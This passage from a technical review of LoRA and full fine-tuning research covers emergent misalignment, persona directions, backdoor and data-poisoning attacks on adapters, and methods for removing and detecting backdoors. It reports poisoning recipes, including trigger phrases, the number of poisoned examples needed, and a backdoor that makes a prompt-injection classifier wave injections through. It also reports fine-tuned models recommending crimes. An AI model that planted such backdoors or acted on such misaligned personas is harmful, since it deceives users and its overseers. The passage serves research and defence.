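W_tuned and W_base hold the dictionary directions for the tuned and base models, and z_Δ contains only the 80% of dictionary entries that the method does not reserve as shared. The training text includes answers written by each model, which makes differences between the models easier to detect.

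Kassem and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning had implanted false beliefs, taught the model to hint at a secret word, given it a preference through number sequences, or trained it on harmful advice. In each model, they examined the three non-shared entries with the most extreme scores, checking each entry by steering with it and reading the passages that activated it. At least one entry passed these checks in all ten models, compared with at most six models for older crosscoders.

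One model had learned false facts about baking. Its base model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with this claim when Kassem and colleagues added the direction they had found. Directions from the models trained on harmful advice also made their base models misbehave. The effect was weaker for a model that had acquired a preference for cats. On unrelated questions, its direction made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

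The base model's later layers could thus turn these directions into the relevant behaviour without further training. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reused existing connections from the directions to the output, but weaker evidence that the directions were already features. The base model may never produce them on its own, and a single dictionary entry could combine several older features, such as those for cakes, temperatures and agreement. An entry can therefore be mainly specific to the fine-tuned model even though the base model can already act on it.

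To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. All non-shared entries scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. This is an easy test, because the activation difference between identical models is exactly zero. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text would be a harder test, because it would show how far entries stand out after harmless training.

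The evidence for reuse is stronger than the evidence for new features, although only the rank-one study and the Gemma-2-9B study examined LoRA specifically. To show convincingly that a feature is new, researchers would need to find a dictionary entry that recurs across dictionaries of the fine-tuned model but has no match in several dictionaries of the base model. Steering the base model with that entry should also fail to produce the behaviour. Even then, the feature might be a combination of older ones, like the hidden unit that came to activate only when two familiar concepts appeared together.

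## Does a low rank make broad misbehaviour more likely?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves outside that task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Some of the models then praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

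To measure broad misbehaviour, researchers ask a fine-tuned model general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The result depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48, as noted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The scoring model and the thresholds also affect the result, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). It is therefore much safer to compare results within one study than between studies.

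### One rank-one adapter is enough

Turner and colleagues (2025) built small misaligned models, which they called model organisms, for laboratory study. The smallest has a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the same setup to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model began to give harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects. They set α to 256, giving a scaling factor of 256, compared with 2 in many ordinary adapters.

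An adapter in a single layer can also be enough to cause broad misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code, with an adapter in one layer at a time. Of the four layers they tried, two produced strong misalignment, one produced a moderate amount and one almost none. The effect was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4, so a low rank can cause misalignment, but a higher rank can cause more.

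### The misalignment direction

A common way to find a direction for misalignment is to average the residual stream over misaligned answers, do the same for aligned answers, and subtract. Let p be the resulting direction, scaled to length one. Researchers can then remove it from an activation vector h by computing

h − (h·p)p.

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), removing the component of h along p gives (0, 4). Researchers can also add the direction to a model that behaves well by replacing h with h + cp, where c sets the strength.

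In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a related direction in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Because they trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, the feature probably existed before the harmful fine-tuning.

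Separately trained models seem to have similar activation shifts. Nadaf compared the models that Turner and colleagues had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their shifts had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) were in the same places in every fine-tuned model examined.

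Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found much less overlap between the directions for different kinds of data after rescaling the activations so that no single direction dominates the cosines. The cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest rescaled cosine between different kinds of data was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice, whereas repeated runs on the same code data gave 0.75 to 0.84. The "persona direction" is therefore better understood as a family of partly related directions, one for each kind of data.

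### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt also ran the most direct test of whether the training method matters. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues, once with a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer and once with full fine-tuning. Both runs used the same starting weights and prompt format, and made one pass through the data. As a control, they repeated the training with secure answers to the coding requests. The table gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

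| Starting model | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full, insecure code | Full, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Base | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the headline figures correspond to 109 and 11 misaligned answers out of 3,200. The contrast held across four training seeds. Under LoRA, the difference between insecure and secure code was 3.3 percentage points, but the 95% interval is wide (0.8 to 6.3), partly because there were only eight questions.

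Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which hides any misalignment that would appear in prose. Drake and Eberstadt therefore tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt raised the share of prose answers in a fully fine-tuned version of the Coder model from about 26% to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned. Full fine-tuning also produced little misalignment when they varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data.

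### From rank 1 to rank 64

If a low rank causes broad misbehaviour, raising the rank should reduce it. Drake and Eberstadt found this pattern in a series of single training runs. The last column gives the cosine between the average activation difference and the persona direction.

| Training | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code | Cosine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
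| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | – |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | – | – | −0.10 |

Between rank 1 and rank 64, misalignment fell by a factor of eight among all answers and a factor of five among coherent prose answers. The switch to code therefore explains only part of the drop.

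However, the scaling factor may have changed along with the rank. Drake and Eberstadt scaled by α/√r, so if α stayed at 64, as in their main experiment, the factor fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. A fair test would tune the scaling and the learning rate separately at each rank.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at around rank 50 and then fell, although some remained at the highest ranks. The overall rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. Both studies found less misalignment at high ranks, but their results differ on whether the lowest ranks produce the most.

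### Movement along the persona direction

The cosines in the table are small but well above the value of about 0.014 typical of random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions. But even at rank 1, the persona direction accounts for only about 3% (0.17²) of the squared length of the average activation difference.

The positive values under LoRA are specific to insecure code, since training on secure code gave cosines near zero. Under full fine-tuning, the values averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code across four seeds, so moving away from the persona seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on this kind of data. We can infer little from it about how the model learned to write insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt also derived the direction from misaligned answers by their LoRA models, which may favour a positive result for those models.

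These measurements help test a rival explanation. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. In one example, Qwen's base model and the misaligned model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower probability.

Drake and Eberstadt found that all their fine-tuned instruction models moved back towards the base model, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80. This happened with both secure and insecure code and with both training methods, but only LoRA on insecure code caused appreciable misbehaviour. LoRA also misaligned the base model, which had no instruction tuning to lose. Losing instruction tuning may contribute to misbehaviour, but it can't explain why the two methods differ.

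### Transplanting and removing the direction

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona direction can cause misbehaviour by taking it from one misaligned model and adding it to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining. Across three seeds, 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. In a larger test with 2,000 answers per condition, the model gave 71 misaligned answers with the persona direction, 18 with a random direction, and 11 with no intervention.

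The transplant experiment excluded a fourth seed because its source model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to estimate a direction. The transplanted direction did not induce misbehaviour in some instruction-tuned recipient models. The results show that the direction can contribute to misalignment, but the effect is small and depends on the recipient.

The removal test used a different model, which Drake and Eberstadt had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, because the model fully fine-tuned on insecure code showed too little misbehaviour to remove. Removing the medical-advice model's own persona direction from a band of late layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction or the direction found with insecure code had no such effect. Removing the model's own direction from every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

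Nadaf identified four directions per layer in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Removing them throughout LoRA training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The model also no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have blocked harmful answers of every kind. Removing the directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

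Editing the weights afterwards was even less effective. The part of the update that Nadaf identified with the persona made up only 0.3% of the update's total size, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. So a direction that stands out in the activations can be hard to isolate in the weights.

### The capacity explanation

Cundy proposed that LoRA has too little freedom to build a new skill for writing insecure code, so the easiest way to make such code more likely is to strengthen an existing persona that would write it. That persona also affects answers on other subjects. In this account, full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill separately. Drake and Eberstadt support this explanation and add several tests.

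One test measured how the training loss changes when the activations move slightly towards the persona. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so the move made the training answers more likely. After full fine-tuning, it was only −0.004, which suggests that the persona no longer helped the model fit those answers. But the initial slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit does not depend on the code being insecure.

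Full fine-tuning also did not pass through a misaligned stage. The share of misaligned answers was at most 0.75% at all eight points measured during training, although the model was already learning to write insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of the finished weight difference, the effect of what remained still pointed away from the persona, even at rank 1. Limiting the rank during training evidently has a different effect from reducing it afterwards.

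A rank-1 adapter has enough storage capacity for the training data here. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of this model could hold about 16 million bits, while the 6,000 code samples would contain at most about 3 million bits even if they averaged 500 tokens each. If a low rank matters, it is probably because it changes which solution training finds first.

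Another result fits this reading. Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 adapter while removing the persona direction from the late layers at every step, then tested it without the removal. Misalignment in coherent prose was 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The rates of insecure code were similar, at 8.0% and 10.4%. The adapter could learn the narrow skill with little help from the persona, so the persona at most made learning it easier.

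Inoculation, which presents the insecure code during training as a legitimate security exercise, reduced misaligned answers under LoRA from 4.75% to zero without any change in rank. With that framing, a harmful persona no longer helps to explain the training answers. However, the model also wrote insecure code less often, so weaker learning may account for part of the improvement.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such narrow solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the harmful data equally well and was better aligned, so changing how training proceeds is evidently not always enough to avoid the shortcut.

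### When full fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour too

The advantage of full fine-tuning disappeared when the training answers were openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same Qwen models on four datasets and rated on a separate scale how explicitly harmful each dataset was.

| Training data | Harm rating | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
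| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The most explicit data did not cause the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the amount depends on how close the training task is to broad misbehaviour inside the model. Under this explanation, bad medical advice is close enough that any fine-tuning method should produce broad misbehaviour, while insecure code is far enough away that only a restricted method learns broad misbehaviour as a shortcut.

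Their direct measurement of distance barely separates medical advice from code. The loss test does better, since its slope after full fine-tuning ranks all four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates. But a random ordering would match one time in 24, and each dataset had only one training run. They also did not train LoRA on the medical data, so their explanation's prediction for that case is untested.

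In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler way to think about distance. They separated the subject of a request, such as medicine or finance, from its task, such as giving advice or summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. Several of the usual test questions ask for advice, so training on bad advice may affect the answers more than training on bad code does. The study does not show whether rank matters, because they used LoRA for all their language models and compared imitation with distillation (learning from another model's predictions).

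Results from other models further weaken the case that LoRA makes broad misbehaviour more likely. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) used full fine-tuning on insecure code for two OpenAI models and rank-32 LoRA for two large Qwen models. With full fine-tuning, average alignment scores fell from 93 to 42 in GPT-4.1 and from 93 to 68 in GPT-4o. With LoRA, they fell from 93 to 61 in Qwen3-235B and from 89 to 54 in Qwen3.5-397B. The models and training platforms differ, so we can't use these scores to rank the methods, but full fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment in the OpenAI models.

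Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B. They cannot measure this distance, and without an independent measure it could be used to explain almost any result.

Model size also matters. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every LoRA rank, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code but gave only 1.7% misaligned answers, compared with 0.5% for its control, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that a low rank makes broad misbehaviour more likely therefore comes mainly from one kind of data and one family of models. The basic contrast was tested with several seeds, but the series of ranks was tested with only one.

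### How robust is the effect?

Rao and colleagues tested whether models can switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the bad behaviour, and the second round of risky training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again.

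They found similar patterns with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, which suggests that rank matters less when the data are openly harmful. They also looked for the sudden rotation of the adapter's vectors that Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. A rotation appeared around step 200 in the first round, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in later rounds. Someone watching only the adapter's weights during training could easily misread such a rotation.

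The educational-framing control that originally defined emergent misalignment can also fail. When Nadaf trained the 14B Qwen model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code had an educational framing. At rates this low, detecting differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning requires many seeds and a broader set of questions.

### An earlier comparison in vision-language models

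Researchers suspected that LoRA was less safe before emergent misalignment was discovered. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA, a chat model fine-tuned to understand images. They gave it harmful requests in text and counted how often it failed to refuse.

| Model and training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, original data | 6.5% | 10.6% |
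| LLaVA 7B, harmful examples removed | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA 13B, original data | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| LLaVA 13B, harmful examples removed | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The original data contained at least 247 examples that a safety classifier flagged as harmful. Removing them eliminated most of the gap between the methods on this test. Zong and colleagues concluded that LoRA had learned more readily from a small amount of harmful data. This result differs from emergent misalignment because the test requests were harmful and the models had only become more willing to answer them.

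## Do backdoors take hold more easily in a low-rank adapter?

In the most direct comparison, LoRA learned backdoors somewhat less readily than full fine-tuning, although a low rank did not prevent it from learning them. Zong and colleagues' result with harmful examples thus does not hold for backdoors. But LoRA is much worse than full fine-tuning at removing a backdoor that the base model already contains.

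### Why a low rank might resist backdoors

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned training examples share a trigger and a label that the attacker chose. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker flips some training labels at random to make the model worse in general.

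Their argument starts from the dot product of two examples' gradients, which determines how much learning one affects the other. For a layer with input vectors h and h′, full fine-tuning contributes a term proportional to h·h′. With LoRA, only B learns at first, so the term becomes

(Ah)·(Ah′) = hᵀAᵀAh′.

The matrix AᵀA has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, so differences between inputs affect the adapter's output along at most r directions. In a BERT-large layer with 1,024 inputs, a rank-8 adapter has 8 such directions, while full fine-tuning has 1,024. With the usual random starting values, each of the adapter's directions has a strength of about 1/3, compared with 1 under full fine-tuning.

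Liang and colleagues describe LoRA's geometry as "smoother", meaning roughly that training can move the model in fewer independent directions. A backdoor has to change the output for inputs with the trigger and leave it alone for the same inputs without it. This is easiest when the two kinds of input have nearly perpendicular gradients, and having fewer directions makes that harder. But it helps an attacker who flips training labels, because flipped labels do the most damage when their gradients overlap with those of clean examples.

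The mathematics assumes an infinitely wide network, in which these dot products stay constant throughout training. In a real adapter, A also changes, and its directions can turn towards the trigger. The main theorem assumes that the two models differ in only one layer, though an appendix extends it to LoRA in every linear layer.

The formula also leaves out the scaling factor α/r. The experiments used rank 8 and α = 16 by default. With these settings, including the factor would multiply each strength by 4, from 1/3 to 4/3, which is more than the strength of 1 in full fine-tuning. The argument therefore has to depend on the number of directions rather than on weaker learning along each one.

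### Testing ranks from 4 to 512

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on six two-way classification tasks, with five runs per setting. On triggered test inputs, LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning by up to 30% on some datasets, but the two were about equal on one. Across ranks from 4 to 512, higher ranks made the model more robust to flipped labels and less robust to backdoors, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that smaller starting values in A make flipped labels more harmful, but in the experiments they had little effect, perhaps because the weights do not stay near their starting values.

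LoRA's advantage also depended on the type of attack. When the trigger was a style of writing, accuracy on triggered inputs was 85.5% with LoRA and 75.3% with full fine-tuning, but when the trigger was in the instructions, accuracy was 53.1% with LoRA and 51.4% with full fine-tuning. A model that gave every input the attacker's label would score about 51%, so both models had learned the instruction backdoor almost completely.

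The gap was also small in a larger model that generates text. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data so that LLaMA-3.2-3B would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Across three types of backdoor, the attack worked 85% to 89% of the time with LoRA and 87% to 93% with full fine-tuning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, which would mean the methods differed by only two to six prompts.

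### How many poisoned examples are enough?

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for two sizes of Qwen2.5 to classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the adapters label an injection harmless if it began with a citation of a particular internet standard. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each result in the table is from a single run or is an average of three.

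| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Twenty-five examples are about 4.4% of the combined data (Lelle gives 4.2%). The larger model needed fewer examples. Results varied most at intermediate numbers of poisoned examples. With five, the success rate in the 7B model ranged from 3% to 58%. Accuracy on clean messages stayed at about 95% or higher in both models, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

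Lelle then varied the rank in the 1.5B model, with 25 poisoned examples each time:

| Rank | Attack success | Accuracy on clean messages |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

The figures for ranks 8 and 32 are averages of three runs, while the figure for rank 16 appears to come from one. α stayed at 16, so the scaling factor α/r fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32. A larger scaling factor therefore cannot explain why the higher ranks did better.

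Lelle and Liang et al. agree that a higher rank makes a backdoor easier to learn. This fits the capacity explanation of emergent misalignment, in which a low rank makes narrow rules harder to learn. Only Liang et al. compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, so Lelle's results don't show which method is more vulnerable to backdoors.

A low rank still does not prevent a backdoor. A rank-8 adapter for this model has about 9 million parameters, far more than it should need to store one simple rule. Training lasted only 200 steps, or between five and six passes through the data, and Lelle did not test longer runs, so the rank-8 adapter may have learned the backdoor more slowly. Even after this short training, an attacker who knew the trigger could succeed about half the time.

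### Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

The number or share of poisoned examples does not by itself determine whether a model learns a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. A copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 of the lists, in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. These lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the control questions.

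Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast by showing the number task without the name, which makes the name the better explanation for the German. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always occur together, so the model can link German to the task instead, and that link has no effect on ordinary conversation.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier in which all the weights were trainable, so it is not specific to LoRA. Lelle's 546 clean messages provided a similar contrast, so the same 25 poisoned examples might have a different effect in other data.

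### Where in the network is the backdoor?

Lelle used activation patching to look for the parts of the 1.5B model that the backdoor depends on. The method runs a clean adapter on inputs with the trigger and records the outputs of one type of matrix. It then runs the poisoned adapter on the same inputs but substitutes the recorded outputs in four neighbouring layers. If the attack stops working, the backdoor depends on the outputs that were replaced. Lelle repeated this for every group of four neighbouring layers among the model's 28.

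| Matrix with substituted outputs | Layers with the largest effect | Successful attacks out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Attention, W_V | 20–23 | 14 |
| MLP, gating matrix | 17–20 | 3 |
| MLP, downward matrix | 18–21 | 1 |

Lelle concludes that the backdoor depends on the MLPs in the middle-to-late layers, most strongly on their downward matrices. The evidence for the MLPs is good, but the larger effect of substituting the downward matrix's output does not show that the change to that matrix matters most. The downward matrix produces the MLP's final output, so substituting it also cancels everything the gating and upward matrices contributed. Poisoning also increased the size of the update most in the gating matrix.

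The role of attention is also less clear than Lelle suggests. Lelle calls the W_V pathway "causally uninvolved", but patching it in the most affected layers prevented 8 of the 22 successful attacks. The test did not cover the query, key or output matrices, and it used only one clean and one poisoned adapter.

Other backdoors depend on other parts of a network. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) describes a toy model with 338,000 parameters in which a trigger made the output negative in tone. The MLPs were essential there too, but the first one had the largest effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that switch the output language of models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. A small set of attention heads, mostly in later layers, represented the output language even without a trigger, and many of the same heads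 were active for languages that had no trigger. A backdoor's location may therefore depend on which existing mechanism it uses.

### What the model learns as the trigger

A model trained on one trigger may respond to others. Lelle expected the adapters to learn a sentence form, such as any citation of a technical standard with a section number. To test this, Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the injections. With 50 poisoned examples, the 1.5B Qwen adapter responded as follows:

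| Phrase before the message | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger from training | 100% |
| Other standards in the same series (RFCs), with a section number | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 90% |
| Standards from other bodies, with a section number | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter had mainly learned to respond to "RFC", which Lelle calls token-level generalisation. The term is slightly imprecise, because the adapter responded equally well to lower-case "rfc", which the model may represent with different tokens. The adapter needed more poisoned data to learn the broader response. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time, while other RFC citations with section numbers worked only 26% of the time.

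Llama-3.2-1B was trained on the same data but learned a different pattern. In the two adapters where the backdoor worked reliably, the attack succeeded 84% to 90% of the time for phrases that began with the letters "per", the first word of the trigger, and 6% to 10% of the time for others. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked, apparently because Llama's tokeniser splits off "per" as a separate token. An upper-case "PER" mostly failed.

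A longer trigger made of common words gave a third result in the 1.5B Qwen model. The adapters responded to close variants of the phrase but to almost nothing else, so no single word had become the trigger. A tester who tries many phrases of the right form could therefore miss a backdoor in one model and find one by accident in another. Lelle also tested statistics of the adapter's weights, which a tester can compute without guessing the trigger.

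### Does clean training remove an inherited backdoor?

A downloaded base model may already contain a backdoor, which is harder to remove with LoRA because LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. In LLaMA, a sentence trigger still worked every time after LoRA but only 14% of the time after full fine-tuning. On a grammar task, however, the attack success rate stayed at 98% or higher after full fine-tuning in every model tested.

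Testing a model early can also miss a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors from pretraining through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Attack success was low just after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format of the finished assistant. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors either, since at 4 billion parameters poisoned models averaged 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%.

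Zhao and colleagues attributed LoRA's failure to the small number of parameters it trains. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue instead that the update is too weak and points in the wrong directions. They analyse a linear classifier with poisoned weights W and an update sBA, where s is the scaling factor. The correct label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input if

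s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × σ₁(W)/σ₁(BA).

Here ρ_bd measures how strongly W pushes triggered inputs towards the attacker's label, ρ_cl measures how strongly the update pushes clean inputs towards the correct label, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change the update's push. The condition requires ρ_cl > ρ_tr. If the top singular values of W and BA are 20 and 0.5, with ρ_bd = 0.5 and ρ_cl − ρ_tr = 0.25, then s must exceed 2 × 40 = 80, whereas ordinary scaling factors are often around 1 or 2.

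The proof contains a slip. It requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. Setting ρ_bd to 1 fixes the proof but raises the threshold. The result is also only a sufficient condition for a single linear layer, so a smaller s might be enough.

An experiment with LLaMA supports the basic idea. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LoRA update, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, but at a factor of 128, accuracy on clean inputs fell too.

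They also suggest that LoRA learns little because the poisoned models can already do the new task. This fits BERT, which classified 76% of film-review sentences correctly before fine-tuning. It doesn't fit LLaMA, which classified only 51% correctly and so had plenty to learn, but whose backdoor still survived LoRA completely.

### Regularising the update

Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, makes three changes to LoRA:

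- During training, it randomly drops part of the pretrained weights' contribution, so the update has to learn more of the clean task.
- It penalises overlap between the update and W's singular vectors.
- After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its strongest channel matches W's.

The table gives the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning on film reviews.

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
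|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 92% and 96% with RoRA. The comparison somewhat favours RoRA, because Luong and Chen reported its best result from several runs but took the LoRA and full fine-tuning results from Zhao and colleagues. However, the differences from LoRA are probably too large to be explained this way. They show that a low-rank update can suppress an inherited backdoor, so rank alone does not explain why ordinary LoRA fails. RoRA was less successful on the grammar task, where the sentence trigger still worked 75% of the time in RoBERTa.

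Most of the benefit can come from the first change, dropping pretrained weights. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, this alone reduced attack success to 12.8%, while the overlap penalty alone left it at 98.4%. The penalty's formula may partly explain the difference. If it includes all the singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix, those vectors span the whole space, so the penalty only shrinks A and B. To target particular directions, it would have to use a subset of the vectors.

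RoRA may also make the model lose skills other than the one being trained. An update that avoids W's leading directions and is as strong as W's top singular value is likely to create intruder dimensions. Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the task they were training, so they would not have detected such a loss.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. In LLaMA, dropping 5% of the pretrained weights instead of 10% left the rare-word trigger working 54% of the time. A user who does not know the trigger would have no direct way to tell which setting had removed the backdoor.

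## Can a malicious adapter be recognised from its weights alone?

When a platform that hosts adapters receives one from a stranger, it knows the base model but not the training data or what phrase might trigger a backdoor. Running test prompts through thousands of adapted models is slow, and will probably miss a backdoor unless one of the prompts comes close to the trigger. Detectors that examine only the weights need no prompts, and several have separated malicious adapters from harmless ones perfectly or almost perfectly, but mostly when the test adapters came from the same training process as those used to build the detector.

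The low-rank format makes this inspection easier because the adapter file contains the change itself, which takes little compute to break down into a few channels per matrix.

### Five statistics for one update

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises each update in five numbers. The table gives these numbers for the earlier 3 by 2 example, which has channels of strength 15 and 3. The last column gives them for a matrix with the same directions and total size, but two equally strong channels.

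| Statistic | Strengths 15 and 3 | Strengths 10.8 and 10.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value, σ₁ | 15 | 10.8 |
| Frobenius norm (total size) | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Concentration, σ₁ divided by the sum of all σ | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread. If π₁, π₂, … are the singular values divided by their sum, the entropy is

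H = −(π₁ ln π₁ + π₂ ln π₂ + …).

In the example, the shares are 15/18 and 3/18, so the entropy is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. The maximum for a rank-16 update is ln 16, or about 2.77. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few entries are extreme.

A backdoor often links a trigger to one fixed response. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected such a simple rule to add one dominant channel, which would raise the concentration and lower the entropy.

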